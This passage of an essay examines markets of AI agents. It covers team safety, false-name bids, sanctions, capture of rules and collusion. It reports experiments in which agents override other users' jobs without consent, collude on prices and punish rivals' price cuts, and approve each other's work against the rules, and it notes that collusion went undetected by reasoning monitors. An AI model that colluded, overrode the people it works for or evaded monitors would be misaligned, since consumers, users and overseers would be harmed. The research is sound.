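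Companies ease the problem with a chain of command. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that AI agents often lack a working one, because the agent that assigns a task can't see much of how the others reason, and the agent that performs it doesn't know the wider context. Tomašev and colleagues propose that the law treat a coordinated system of agents as a single accountable entity, much like a company. Their proposal suits a group agent better than an aggregate. The reservation systems have no shared funds to pay damages and no common management to change their behaviour. Their owners and the booking platform can pay damages and change how the systems behave, so a law that requires good records and makes those parties liable could close much of the gap.

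A bad joint result is harder to notice, since it may not look like anyone's mistake. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents with a shared record had eight jobs to complete. Groups running on one of the models completed 6.00 on average. Giving each agent a different number raised this to 7.25, while giving all nine the same number lowered it to 5.12. Total demand for one of the resources was almost the same in these two conditions, but they differed in how evenly the requests fell across groups. The remedy needed no collective agent, but someone outside the groups had to see the waste and find its cause.

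### One agent per user

Paliskara and colleagues measured what users lose when each has a separate agent. In one arrangement, a single coordinator served every user. In the others, each user had their own agent, and the agents either could or could not talk to each other. The researchers tested up to five models in 77 scenarios, usually running each arrangement 20 times per scenario.

In one set of scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget for AI computation that was too small for all their jobs. Each researcher's opening message conveyed how important the jobs were. The table shows average results for two models as a percentage of the best achievable value.

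| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinator | 64 | 32 |
| Separate agents that can talk | 30 | 12 |
| Separate agents that can't talk | 7 | 2 |

Larger teams had more idle members. The share of Sonnet agents that ever did anything fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about 4 to 7 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a good total can hide that agents overrode some of the people they affected.

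The gap was smaller when four agents had to get software fixes tested and merged before a deadline. Opus teams achieved 81 per cent of the best possible value, compared with 92 per cent for the coordinator. In group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured a user's special request about twice as often as the teams did. Teams in the clinic also did worse overall, but adding three instructions, including one to book urgent patients the same day, raised the Opus team's success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent. The coordinator's success rate was 84.3 per cent without those instructions.

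These experiments show the kind of problem that designed incentives are meant to solve, but not how agents behave under such incentives, because no one paid for the resources they used. Teams rarely put the most valuable work first, and an auction could make them do so if each agent understood what its user's jobs were worth. Charges might also discourage agents from spending tokens on jobs they never finish. But prices can't help an agent that never acts, and they wouldn't have fixed the group orders, where agents often checked out before a relevant message had reached them. An institution without payments, which blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, rescued 73 per cent of failed Opus runs, compared with 46 per cent when the researchers simply ran them again.

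The comparison also concerns usefulness more than safety. The coordinator did well partly because it saw every user's request and controlled every action, and those same powers would make a hostile coordinator dangerous. A middle course is to keep a separate agent for each user but give the team a leader. In the computing scenarios, Paliskara and colleagues added a leader with no jobs of its own to teams of Claude agents. Even a leader that could only give advice improved the result at every team size. Teams of four and eight beat the coordinator when their leader was told to rank jobs by value.

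### A team with no one in charge of safety

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of well-trained agents with a common goal are often unsafe, which suggests that shared aims cannot replace incentives. In one task, agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a condition that was fatal in the scenario if missed. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than 1,000 dollars per patient, but it could not do both. Catching 95 per cent of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients meant treating at least 27 people. Treating 27 at 4,000 dollars each and discharging the other 73 at 500 dollars each costs 1,445 dollars per patient, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up.

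Either a single agent did this task, or a manager divided it among eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases the program caught was 59 percentage points lower when the team wrote it. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A model's results on its own, or in one kind of team, therefore don't predict how safe it will be in another kind of team.

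Team members tested the complete sepsis program less often than the single agent did, found fewer harms and were less likely to fix those they found. Across the models, the single agent scored 24 points higher, but the gap fell to 4 points once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for these three behaviours. The behaviours explained much less of the gap for the news recommender. Group chat and mutual review didn't reliably help in either task, and telling every programmer to take responsibility for safety didn't close the gap on sepsis. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's work, raised the sepsis score by 26 points. Adding a written safety specification brought the gain to 32.

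These agents had no competing interests and received no payments, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about a market. It is evidence against relying on shared aims alone. Self-interested agents that earn money for separate parts of a job would have even less reason to check the whole. A designer could pay one of them to check, but would then have to determine whether it had checked carefully or only appeared to.

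In a third task, teams of agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients, and an ethics lead outside the normal chain of delegation had authority over the rest. With Claude Opus 4.1, these teams scored better on ethics than a single agent did. A market could have a similar overseer with power only to halt a job and alert people. It would monitor the joint result without directing the traders towards a common goal. Rival firms are unlikely to give one another's agents that power, so whoever controls the market's rules would have to grant it.

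## Collusion and false identities under fixed rules

Premise 5 is that the rules stay in force against strategic participants. The proofs for incentive-compatible rules assume that each participant acts alone and under one name. Agents that coordinate their reports, or an owner who sends several agents under different names, can defeat many of these rules without changing or breaking them.

### Two losing bidders that win together

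A rule can be strategy-proof and still let two agents gain by changing their reports together. Suppose a provider auctions an hour on each of two machines using VCG, which charges each winner for the loss it causes the others. Agent 1 has a job worth 10 dollars that needs both machines. Agents 2 and 3 each need one machine and value it at 2 dollars. If all three bid honestly, agent 1 gets both machines and pays 4 dollars, the total value that agents 2 and 3 lose.

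If agents 2 and 3 each bid 10 instead, their bids total 20 and each gets a machine. Without agent 2, the best total for the other two would be 10, and agent 3's reported value in the chosen outcome is also 10, so agent 2 pays nothing. Neither does agent 3, for the same reason. The machines go to jobs worth 4 dollars instead of 10, and the provider's revenue falls from 4 dollars to zero.

Neither agent could do this alone. If agent 2 bids 10 while agent 3 honestly bids 2, both still win, but agent 2 pays 10 − 2 = 8 dollars for a machine worth 2. When both bid 10, each agent's bid reduces the other's payment to zero. Neither can then do better by backing out, so they need no side payments or threats. *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* (Ausubel and Milgrom, 2006) lists this kind of collusion among the weaknesses that help explain why auctioneers rarely use VCG.

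### One owner with two names

A single agent that values the pair of machines at 4 dollars can use the same trick. If it bids honestly, it loses to agent 1. If it registers under two names and bids 10 dollars for one machine under each, it gets both for nothing and gains 4 dollars. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2004) called these false-name bids and proved, in *The Effect of False-Name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, that no auction for combinations of items can both withstand them and always choose an efficient outcome. The auctioneer can't tell the cheat from two real small bidders, because their bids look the same.

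The trick works because agent 1 needs both machines. Ausubel and Milgrom explain that VCG is safe from false names, and from collusion among losing bidders, when the items are substitutes for every bidder. In a second-price auction for one item, a second name is useless because an extra bid can only raise the price. But AI agents will often need things together, such as several machines at once, or a dataset and the computing power to analyse it.

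Other rules are also vulnerable to false names. In a majority vote, every extra name is an extra vote. If each user receives 100 tokens to spend on shared resources, an owner with ten names has 1,000. Peer prediction, which pays agents according to how well their reports predict one another, can fail completely. In the example with types H and L, two honest agents earn ⅔ each on average, but they would earn 7/9 each if both always reported H, and the human would learn nothing from their reports. Separate agents can't rely on such a deal, since either could then earn 1 by switching to L. An owner of both names doesn't have to trust anyone else to keep the deal, and cares only about the total, which rises from 12/9 to 14/9.

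Rewards for recruiting can also encourage participants to create false identities. In a diffusion auction, the seller gives buyers an incentive to invite other buyers. *Probabilistic Mechanism Design in Diffusion Auctions* (2026) shows that a buyer can improve its chance of winning, or its reward, by inviting fake identities. The paper constructs auctions that withstand this, but one variant gives up that protection to strengthen the incentive to invite others.

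### Names that cost almost nothing

False identities take less work to run with AI agents than with accounts a person has to operate, because an owner can copy an agent and leave the copies to run themselves. Systems that verify people use biometric data or social connections to check that each account belongs to a different human. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that these checks don't work for agents, because agents have no body to measure and an operator can duplicate their abilities at almost no cost.

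Large numbers of agents already belong to few owners. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an investigation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Security researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, or one for every 88 agents. A rule that counts agents would give some of these owners a great deal of influence, even though owning many agents isn't cheating.

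Reputation systems count agents in this way. According to *AgentValve* (2026), people had registered more than 550,000 agent identities by October 2026 in markets based on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined reviews of agents on three blockchains and flagged reviewers whose accounts shared a source of funds. They made up 73.5 per cent of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2 per cent on BSC and 90.6 per cent on Base. A shared source of funds doesn't prove fraud, but the ratings depend heavily on these accounts. On BSC and Base, most agents with flagged reviews had no valid reviews left once those were removed. The only built-in defence stops an identity from reviewing itself, and an owner can get round it by opening another account.

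### High prices without an agreement

Collusion, unlike the use of false names, can arise without anyone planning it. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profit, and could leave notes for its next turn. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion or price wars. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

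Each unit cost 1 dollar to make. In the single-period equilibrium, both firms charge 1.47 dollars and earn about 22 dollars each. A company that owned both firms would charge 1.92 and earn about 34 from each. To keep prices that high, each separate firm has to pass up the short-term gain from undercutting the other. By the experiment's demand formula, a firm that dropped its price to 1.65 while its rival stayed at 1.92 would earn about 41 in that period, and the rival would earn about 19.

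GPT-4 agents soon settled on prices above the competitive level. When their instructions warned against undermining profitability, their combined profit came close to the monopoly level. When the instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually sells more, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the first set of instructions, and prices averaged 1.79. They also rewound some of the GPT-4 runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set higher prices, so concern about price wars partly caused the high prices.

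They found something similar in repeated first-price auctions between two bidders that valued the item equally. Competition should push both bids up to that value, but the seller's earnings depended largely on one sentence from the bidders' owners. When it reminded the agents that lower bids mean lower payments, they often bid far less, and each kept an average profit of 11.5 per cent of the item's value. Agents reminded that higher bids win more often kept 0.6 per cent.

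Agents can also collude by dividing a market. In 2024 Lin and colleagues had language-model firms choose how much of two products to make, where each firm could make a different one more cheaply. Pierucci and colleagues note that in all ten reported runs, the firm with lower costs for a product effectively took over that product. Later studies suggest that such collusion is robust. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that automatically tuning agents' instructions for profit made their collusion more stable, and that it carried over to new markets. Owners have an incentive to tune instructions this way. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairing models of different sizes didn't prevent collusion, because the smaller model could follow the larger one's price.

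These experiments show the limits of a guarantee that no agent can gain by deviating alone. At the competitive price, no firm can gain in a single period by changing only its own price. The agents still moved away from that price, because they interacted repeatedly and both could gain from higher prices. None of these markets used a strategy-proof rule, so the experiments don't show how agents would behave under VCG.

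### Whether anyone punishes a price cut

High prices alone don't prove that a cartel exists. In a cartel, firms avoid undercutting one another because they expect retaliation. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for retaliation by copying a running market, forcing one firm in the copy to cut its price, and comparing the rival's next price in the two versions. If both firms charge 1.81 and the experimenters cut one price to 1.63, a rival that also drops to 1.63 has matched the full cut. A firm that cares only about current profit would match between 29 and 44 per cent of a cut, so only a stronger response counts as punishment.

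Of nine models that set prices without special training, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, by matching them almost exactly. Even so, prices looked like a cartel's in only two of its eight sessions. Most of the other high prices came from crude rules that ignored the market. Tran and Yu also trained a small model against different opponents. After training against a rival that copied its last price, the model kept its price high but never responded to cuts. After training against a rival that undercut it, the model learned to match cuts, and in four of nine training runs its response was strong enough to make a 10 per cent cut unprofitable. Both kinds of agent could earn the same near-monopoly profits when paired with copies of themselves.

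If agents charge high prices only because they misread the market, a designer might bring prices down by giving them better information, and a competitor could undercut them without provoking a price war. Agents that punish price cuts, however, may discourage competitors from undercutting them.

### Telling agents not to collude

A written ban on collusion would be the easiest remedy, but the evidence on whether it works is mixed. Explicit instructions against collusion lowered prices in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tested a small DeepSeek model, and its agents raised their average price from $1.67 to $1.90 and earned less when told to avoid collusion. Similar instructions worked better with GPT-5.4.

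The paper also casts doubt on catching collusion by reading agents' reasoning. The researchers moved the model's profits from almost the competitive level to 78 per cent of the way to the monopoly level by adjusting its internal activity. Another model that read the written reasoning put the probability of collusion at 32 to 34 per cent throughout, although a monitor that watched prices would have seen the change.

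Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested a warning, a penalty and a new competitor on DeepSeek-V3.1 agents, using the instructions that had produced the highest prices. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, the agents' prices averaged 0.57 without intervention, 0.24 with a warning that the market was monitored, and 0.08 with a penalty. Adding a third seller that chose random prices near the old competitive level pushed the agents' prices below the competitive price for the new market. These figures are rough because each condition had only seven runs.

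The penalty grew with each firm's accumulated overcharge. Garra based it on a model by the economist Joseph Harrington, in which damages that rise with the overcharge lower a cartel's price, but a fixed fine does not. If the fine is the same at every price, a cartel that has decided to risk it may as well charge the full monopoly price. The agents weren't told about the penalty and saw only lower profits, so they appear to have responded to the lost profit rather than to a prohibition. This is some of the best evidence for premise 2 in a market where agents meet repeatedly.

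How the fines are set seems to matter. In the study of the small DeepSeek model, the same model played a "warden" that set the fines. The fines came to only a few per cent of profit even though prices stayed high, and the average price barely changed.

### A public ladder of sanctions

Pierucci and colleagues' "Institutional AI" framework puts the rules outside the agents in a *governance graph*. This public document lists each standing a participant can have, the evidence that moves it from one to another, and the consequences.

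In the main test, a firm starts in good standing and can move to a warning, then to fines, and finally to a temporary suspension that forces its production to zero. It can return to good standing after a set time or by improving its conduct. A program called the Oracle applies fixed formulas to public market results and opens a case when the figures look suspicious. A second program, the Controller, imposes only the consequences that the document lists and records each one in a permanent log. The evidence consists of what the firms produced, so neither program needs to detect secret messages or infer the agents' motives.

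The sanctions are meant to satisfy a deterrence condition,

pS ≥ Δπ,

where Δπ is the extra profit that a firm earns per round by colluding, S is the expected cost of the sanctions once they begin, and p is the probability that the evidence triggers them. If the condition holds, even a firm that cares only about profit does better by competing.

In the test market, two firms each decide how much of two products to make. Each firm can make one product for 40 dollars a unit and the other for 50, and each firm has a different cheaper product. If Q is the total output of a product, its price is 100 − Q/2. In the competitive equilibrium, each firm makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, and earns about 1,444 dollars a round. If each firm instead makes 60 units of its cheaper product and leaves the other to its rival, each earns 1,800 dollars, so Δπ is about 356 dollars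 a round.

Pierucci and colleagues define p as the probability of sanctions within a monitoring window, but Δπ as the gain from a single round. Both sides of the condition have to cover the same period, so with a window of W rounds it should read pS ≥ WΔπ. Suppose a colluding firm has an even chance of a fine of 1,350 dollars, which is 75 per cent of its profit for the round. The expected fine of 675 dollars is more than the 356 dollars the firm gains from colluding for one round, but less than the roughly 1,780 dollars it gains over a five-round window.

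### The Cournot experiment

Pierucci and colleagues tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in this Cournot market, where firms choose quantities, pairing each model with itself and with each of the others. Each of the six pairings played 15 times under each of three conditions, for 90 runs per condition. In the first condition, firms had no rules against collusion. In the second, their instructions prohibited collusion and market division. In the third, firms faced the ladder of sanctions and received a notice each round about their standing. Fines rose from 35 to 75 and then 100 per cent of a round's profit, with a minimum of 200 dollars.

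The researchers graded each run by how far the firms specialised and how concentrated each product's output became, compared with the competitive equilibrium. The table gives the percentage of runs in each grade.

| Collusion | No rules | Written prohibition | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 11.1 | 11.1 | 47.8 |
| Moderate | 17.8 | 20.0 | 27.8 |
| Strong | 21.1 | 24.4 | 18.9 |
| Severe | 50.0 | 44.4 | 5.6 |

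Sanctions reduced the average grade in all six pairings. The written prohibition made no reliable difference, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents had a worse average grade with it than without it. Pairs of agents from different developers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

The sanctions worked largely by punishing firms repeatedly. The Controller issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one enforcement action. If the deterrence condition had held and firms had understood it, they would have competed from the start and incurred few fines. Instead, one GPT-5 Mini firm had paid more than 3,000 dollars by round 25 and still faced a penalty rate of 100 per cent. Some firms may have learned only from paying fines, which would be too late if the first offence did serious damage.

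The experiment also judged success by nearly the same measures of concentration and specialisation that the Oracle monitored to trigger fines. The results are therefore strong evidence that firms moved away from the pattern that attracted fines, but weaker evidence that customers were better off. Without rules, the two firms together earned about 79,800 dollars in an average run, less than 28 rounds of competitive profit. If the runs lasted 50 rounds, as in the study by Lin and colleagues that the experiment replicates, firms that divided the market earned less on average than competing firms would have.

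Firms can adjust their behavior to stay just within a fixed threshold. One condition for recovering good standing is that a concentration index, the sum of the squared market shares, is no higher than 0.65. Two firms that split a product 77 to 23 meet this condition, although the competitive split is 64 to 36. Firms could therefore stay within the limit and still keep part of the gain from dividing the market. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge this danger and recommend testing the rules against agents that look for loopholes.

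The test also doesn't show how much of the effect came from the fines. Unlike the written prohibition, the notices included instructions to diversify production and the number of good rounds each firm still needed. A fourth condition, with the same notices but no fines, would show whether firms were responding to the fines or to the repeated advice. The test also had only two firms, whose output was fully public. With hundreds of firms and some private deals, p would probably be much lower, so the sanctions would have to be larger.

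### Collusion that outlasts its reward

The penalties in these experiments applied from the start. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, studied penalties introduced after collusion had begun. Two agents each checked a piece of code, rather than setting prices, and then decided whether to accept the other's result. The rules allowed an agent to accept only after reading the complete record of the other's work, but the message limit made sending that record impossible. Each agent earned 10 points for correctly judging whether the other's work was sound, which usually favoured accepting it despite the rule. Cahyono saved each pair's history once both agents had accepted twice in the same round, then continued it under different conditions.

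A penalty of 10 points for each improper acceptance had no significant effect. With the penalty, accepting sound work earned 10 − 10 = 0 points, no more than rejecting it, and accepting faulty work lost 10 points, while rejecting it earned 10. An agent that maximised its points would have rejected everything. The share of rounds in which both agents accepted fell from 83 to 66 per cent with GPT-6-Luna and hardly changed with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. When a message also explained the violation, the share fell to 19 per cent with GPT-6-Luna, but only to 82 and 86 per cent with the other two. The agents had four rounds to adjust, so a longer test might have shown a larger response.

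Replacing one member of a colluding pair didn't stop the collusion reliably while the reward continued. The newcomer always followed the rule at first, but collusion returned within five rounds in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. It also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer was a different model. Suspending an offender may therefore achieve little if its partner remains and the same conduct is still rewarded.

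Erasing both agents' memories ended the collusion after the reward had stopped. Letting the agents send complete records also ended it, by removing its cause. They then read the records and accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work. Removing the cause suits a workplace where the designer wrote an impossible rule, but it is harder in a pricing market, where profit itself causes the collusion.

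### Proving that two agents have different owners

The direct way to counter false names is to require identification. Tomašev and colleagues include persistent cryptographic identities in their plan for agent markets. A market can use these to recognise returning agents and hold their records against them, but not to prove that two agents have different owners. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), which proposes an identity system for agents, lists among its threats an adversary who runs a swarm of agents, each with a valid identity. To stop the two-name trick, a market has to link every agent to its principal and treat all agents of one principal as a single bidder.

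*Toward Web 4.0* suggests that a uniqueness test for agents might use a model's fingerprint, a statement from the operator, or a deposit. A fingerprint can't distinguish two honest firms that use the same model, and an operator can lie. A fee for each name can exclude honest bidders. In the auction of two machines, the cheat gains 4 dollars by using two names, so a fee of 2 dollars per name would remove its profit. But an honest agent that values one machine at 2 dollars can gain at most 2 dollars, so the fee would also remove its reason to bid. A refundable deposit burdens honest bidders less, but it deters the cheat only if the market can find out who is behind the names and keep the deposit.

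Looking for suspiciously similar behaviour has limits too. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) points out that identical reports can come from independent observations, while very different-looking reports can be reworked versions of one observation. It proves that no method that uses only the reports can always tell these cases apart, so a market needs evidence about where the reports came from.

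Reliable identification would stop one owner from posing as two, but agents 2 and 3 are separate bidders, so they could register honestly and still each bid 10.

### Rules that leave less to gain

Another reply is to choose rules that make collusion unprofitable. Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort developed this approach in *Collusion Under Asymmetric Information* (1997) and *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (2000), starting from the idea that colluders also have secrets from each other. In the earlier second-price auction, three agents valued an hour of computing at 10, 7 and 4 dollars. If the second agent stays out, the first pays 4 dollars instead of 7, and the two can share the 3 dollars saved. But to agree on a split, they have to know how much the second agent's absence saves. The second agent has a reason to exaggerate that amount, and the first can't check it.

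Laffont and Martimort therefore treat the secret deal as a mechanism. It has to give the colluders a reason to be honest with each other, and it can't pay out more money than it takes in. Given these limits, a designer can choose rules under which no such deal is worth making. Without collusion, a designer can use correlations in what agents know to get the best possible outcome, as Bergemann and colleagues' peer scores do. Laffont and Martimort found that the best rules that withstand collusion generally fall short of that outcome, so peer scores would probably achieve less if they also had to prevent collusion.

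AI agents may also have fewer secrets from one another than human colluders do. Two agents with the same owner can share everything they know, and copies of one model could show each other their instructions. If they do, the secrecy that Laffont and Martimort rely on to hinder collusion largely disappears, so identification becomes more important for this approach as well.

A designer can also set prices without using bids. If the provider charges a fixed 3 dollars per machine, agent 1 buys both for 6 dollars, and agents 2 and 3 don't buy. They can't lower the price by coordinating, and the agent that values the pair at 4 dollars gains nothing by using a second name. But without bids to guide it, the provider may choose a bad price. At 6 dollars per machine, it would sell nothing. At 1 dollar, all the agents would want machines and there wouldn't be enough. If the provider then allocated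 them by lottery, an agent could improve its chances by entering under extra names.

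## How participants could capture the rules

A provider that sells machines at a fixed price will sometimes get the price wrong, and someone then has to choose a new one. The agents that buy the machines have a stake in that choice. *Capture* means that participants gain influence over how the rules are made, tuned or enforced, and use it to serve their own interests. Premise 5 requires the rules to withstand capture too.

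### A second game about the rules

Törnberg sorts the rules for AI agents into three kinds, following the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries. *Operational* rules govern everyday actions, such as how agents bid for computing time and what the winner pays. *Collective-choice* rules determine who can change the operational rules, and how. *Constitutional* rules determine who takes part in those choices and what they may not change. In a computing market, for example, a committee of customers might set fees by majority vote, under a charter that fixes who sits on the committee. An agent that can't gain by lying in the auction may still gain by influencing the committee.

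This kind of influence is valuable because changing the rules alone can change the results. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) reports an experiment in which changes to rules, such as the order of moves, changed the joint outcome for language-model agents even though their preferences, payoff instructions and identities stayed the same.

Leonid Hurwicz, who shared the 2007 Nobel Prize for founding mechanism design, discussed this problem in his prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). He pointed out that players may have illegal strategies as well as the ones the rules allow, and he called the game that includes both kinds the "true game". Economists sometimes argue that an equilibrium needs no enforcement because no player gains by changing strategy alone, and Hurwicz replied that this covers only the legal strategies.

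In the earlier second-price auction for an hour of computing, with values of 10, 7 and 4 dollars, the first agent wins and pays 7. If it gives an employee of the auctioneer 1 dollar to discard the 7-dollar bid, it pays 4 for the hour instead and ends up 2 dollars better off. The proof that honest bidding is best doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the choice of what to bid. Hurwicz considers enforcement successful when illegal strategies are less attractive than legal ones, which here requires an expected penalty of more than 2 dollars.

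### Lobbying and voting

Participants can also change the rules legally. Suppose the committee is considering a fee that would earn ten large agents 50 dollars each and cost a thousand users 1 dollar each. The users would lose 1,000 dollars in total, while the agents would gain only 500. But if a campaign for the fee costs 100 dollars, each agent can pay 10 and still gain 40. The users could match that spending with 10 cents each. But a user whose 10 cents raise the chance of defeating the fee by a tenth of a percentage point can expect only a tenth of a cent in return, so most won't contribute.

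The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little to lose. In 1971 George Stigler argued that, for similar reasons, industries often obtain the regulation that suits them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) cites the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to influence governments and public attitudes.

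AI agents might help the thousand users. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* argues that cheap AI agents could let people bargain over harms that were once too costly to organise against. A user's agent could read the proposed fee for a fraction of a cent and pledge to pay 10 cents if enough others do the same. But the ten large agents can use the same tools, and can register fake supporters if the committee counts names, so it isn't clear which side would gain more.

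The best evidence on how AI agents vote on rules comes from a simulation in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026). Five language-model agents shared a fishery and wrote their own laws as short computer programs. A law could set catch limits, move money between agents or expel a member. Software tested each proposal, the agents voted, and a law that won a majority stayed in force. The catch limits were operational rules, and majority voting was a collective-choice rule. The testing software served as part of a constitution because it rejected any law that created money and the agents couldn't alter it.

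Agents running on seven of the eight models voted in their own interest. They were less willing to pass a law they had written if the test showed that it would expel them rather than another agent. Qwen 3.5 122B approved laws it had written 85 per cent of the time when they would expel another agent and 3 per cent when they would expel its own.

The way a law was drafted also affected how people voted. Rehm put versions of one law to many voters. They approved it 8 per cent of the time when the preview named a member who would have to leave at once, and 55 per cent when the expulsion would come only in a later crisis. The gap remained when voters were shown the full program, although most of them described the expulsion in their own words. A participant that drafts laws could therefore get a harmful clause passed by delaying its effect. The simulation demonstrates self-interested voting and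 the power of drafting. So far, the claim that AI agents would also organise and pay for campaigns, as the ten agents do in the example, rests only on argument.

### Prices tuned on past behaviour

A designer can have software adjust the rules instead of a committee. *The AI Rules Are Being Rewritten By The Players Themselves* (Tshilidzi Marwala, United Nations University, 2026) notes that AI systems can now search through millions of possible rules and simulate how participants would respond. If the software learns from what participants do, they can influence it through their behaviour.

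Suppose a provider uses software to offer a buyer an hour of computing each day at a take-it-or-leave-it price, and each hour is worth 10 dollars to the buyer. Today's price is 6 dollars. If the buyer accepts, the software raises tomorrow's price to 9 dollars, on the assumption that the buyer will pay more. If the buyer refuses, the software lowers it to 3 dollars. A buyer that accepts on both days gains 4 + 1 = 5 dollars. A buyer that refuses today and accepts tomorrow gains 7 dollars, and the provider's revenue falls from 15 dollars to 3. A buyer that considers only one day should accept any price below what the hour is worth to it. Each offer is therefore strategy-proof on its own, but the two together are not, because today's answer affects tomorrow's price.

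The trick is profitable because the price depends on one buyer's answers. If the software averaged the answers of a thousand similar buyers, a buyer that refused would give up 4 dollars today to lower tomorrow's price by less than a cent. The software could also set each buyer's price using only the other buyers' answers, much as a second-price auction charges the winner according to the other bids. Neither remedy works well against an owner that uses hundreds of names, or against buyers that agree to refuse together. Both make the price less accurate for a buyer that really differs from the rest.

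People already adapt to software in this way. Trivedi and colleagues give the example of job applicants who adjust their résumés once employers screen them automatically. They call exploiting past patterns "self-undermining" because the more aggressively a system exploits regularities in old data, the faster others change the behaviour that produced them. They also point out that AI systems can adapt within days to changes that take organisations months. The case for expecting AI agents to manipulate learned prices rests on this reasoning and the numerical example, not on a test.

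### Monitors and appeals

A market that handles thousands of transactions an hour will probably need AI agents to monitor it, and perhaps to hear appeals. If a monitor's decision can cost a firm 100 dollars, the firm would gain by paying any smaller bribe for a favourable decision. As with fines, the money would matter to the company that operates the monitor rather than to the monitor itself. Kulveit and colleagues note that governments may prefer AI officials because, if successfully controlled, they don't take bribes or build their own power. A participant that wants to corrupt such an official has to influence whoever controls it.

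A second monitor could watch the first, but then a third would have to watch the second. Hurwicz took his lecture's title from the Roman poet Juvenal's question about who would guard the guards. Hurwicz described an agency whose members took bribes and gave a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to their own supervisors. The chain ended when senior judicial officials set up a sting operation and had the corrupt members arrested. Hurwicz thought the officials probably acted out of self-interest, since the operation helped their careers and protected them from blame.

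Participants might also take over these posts themselves. Törnberg runs MoltJournal, a scientific journal for AI research agents. The people or organisations operating the agents earn credits when their agents review papers adequately, and spend them to submit papers. Törnberg warns that such a system can encourage superficial reviews and collusion. Promoting reviewers with good records may also concentrate power among established reviewers. Two operators could raise each other's scores until their agents held most of the editorial posts, and those agents could then judge any complaints about how they were promoted.

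The agents on OpenAI's message board tried to defeat a monitor in practice, but they did so from outside the scoring system. Simulations have come closer to showing corrupt inspectors. In Cahyono's, pairs of agents kept approving each other's work without reading it in full.

An appeals body can also favour some participants without being bribed. Baronchelli cites an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which AI assistants chose between comparable products or papers. The assistants chose the ones described by a language model more often than human judges did. If similar models decided appeals, a person who wrote an appeal unaided might do worse than a firm whose agent wrote one.

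### Leaving for a laxer platform

Suppose a platform earns 1,000 dollars a month in fees from a firm whose agents trade there. The platform starts requiring agents to post a bond before risky jobs, which costs the firm 300 dollars a month. If the firm moved to a rival platform without this rule, it would lose 200 dollars a month in trade. Leaving would save the firm 100 dollars a month and cost the platform 1,000, so the platform has a strong reason to waive the bond. It is especially likely to do so if the bond mainly protects people who pay the platform nothing.

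The firms that most need watching may also find it easiest to leave, because they may be glad to start again on a platform that has no access to their bad records. A firm with a good record loses some of the benefit of that record by moving.

Kulveit and colleagues describe the same problem between countries. If some countries limit AI to preserve human influence and others don't, the most powerful economies may become those where people have the least influence. No one has yet demonstrated this route with AI agents, but the agents would need no new ability, since their owners can make the threat.

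A common minimum standard for all platforms would remove the laxer alternative. It would also remove a protection for users, who need somewhere to go if their own platform treats them badly. And participants would have much more reason to try to influence whoever wrote the standard, because a single concession would apply everywhere.

### The auctioneer's invented bid

The designer may have an incentive to break its own rules. In the auction with values of 10, 7 and 4, the provider should charge the winner 7 dollars. If it falsely claims to have received another bid of 9, it collects 9 dollars instead. The winner can't detect the lie, because a real bid of 9 would have led to the same charge.

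In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) say that a bidder has an "innocent explanation" if what it saw could have happened with the auctioneer following the rules. They assume that each bidder sees only its own messages, whether it won and what it paid. An auction is *credible* if the auctioneer can't gain by breaking the rules in ways that always leave every bidder with an innocent explanation. They study auctions that maximise the seller's expected revenue, where only winners pay and bidders' values are independent and drawn from the same range. These auctions can have at most two of three properties: being credible, being strategy-proof, and having each bidder act only once.

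| | Credible | Strategy-proof | Each bidder acts once |
|---|---|---|---|
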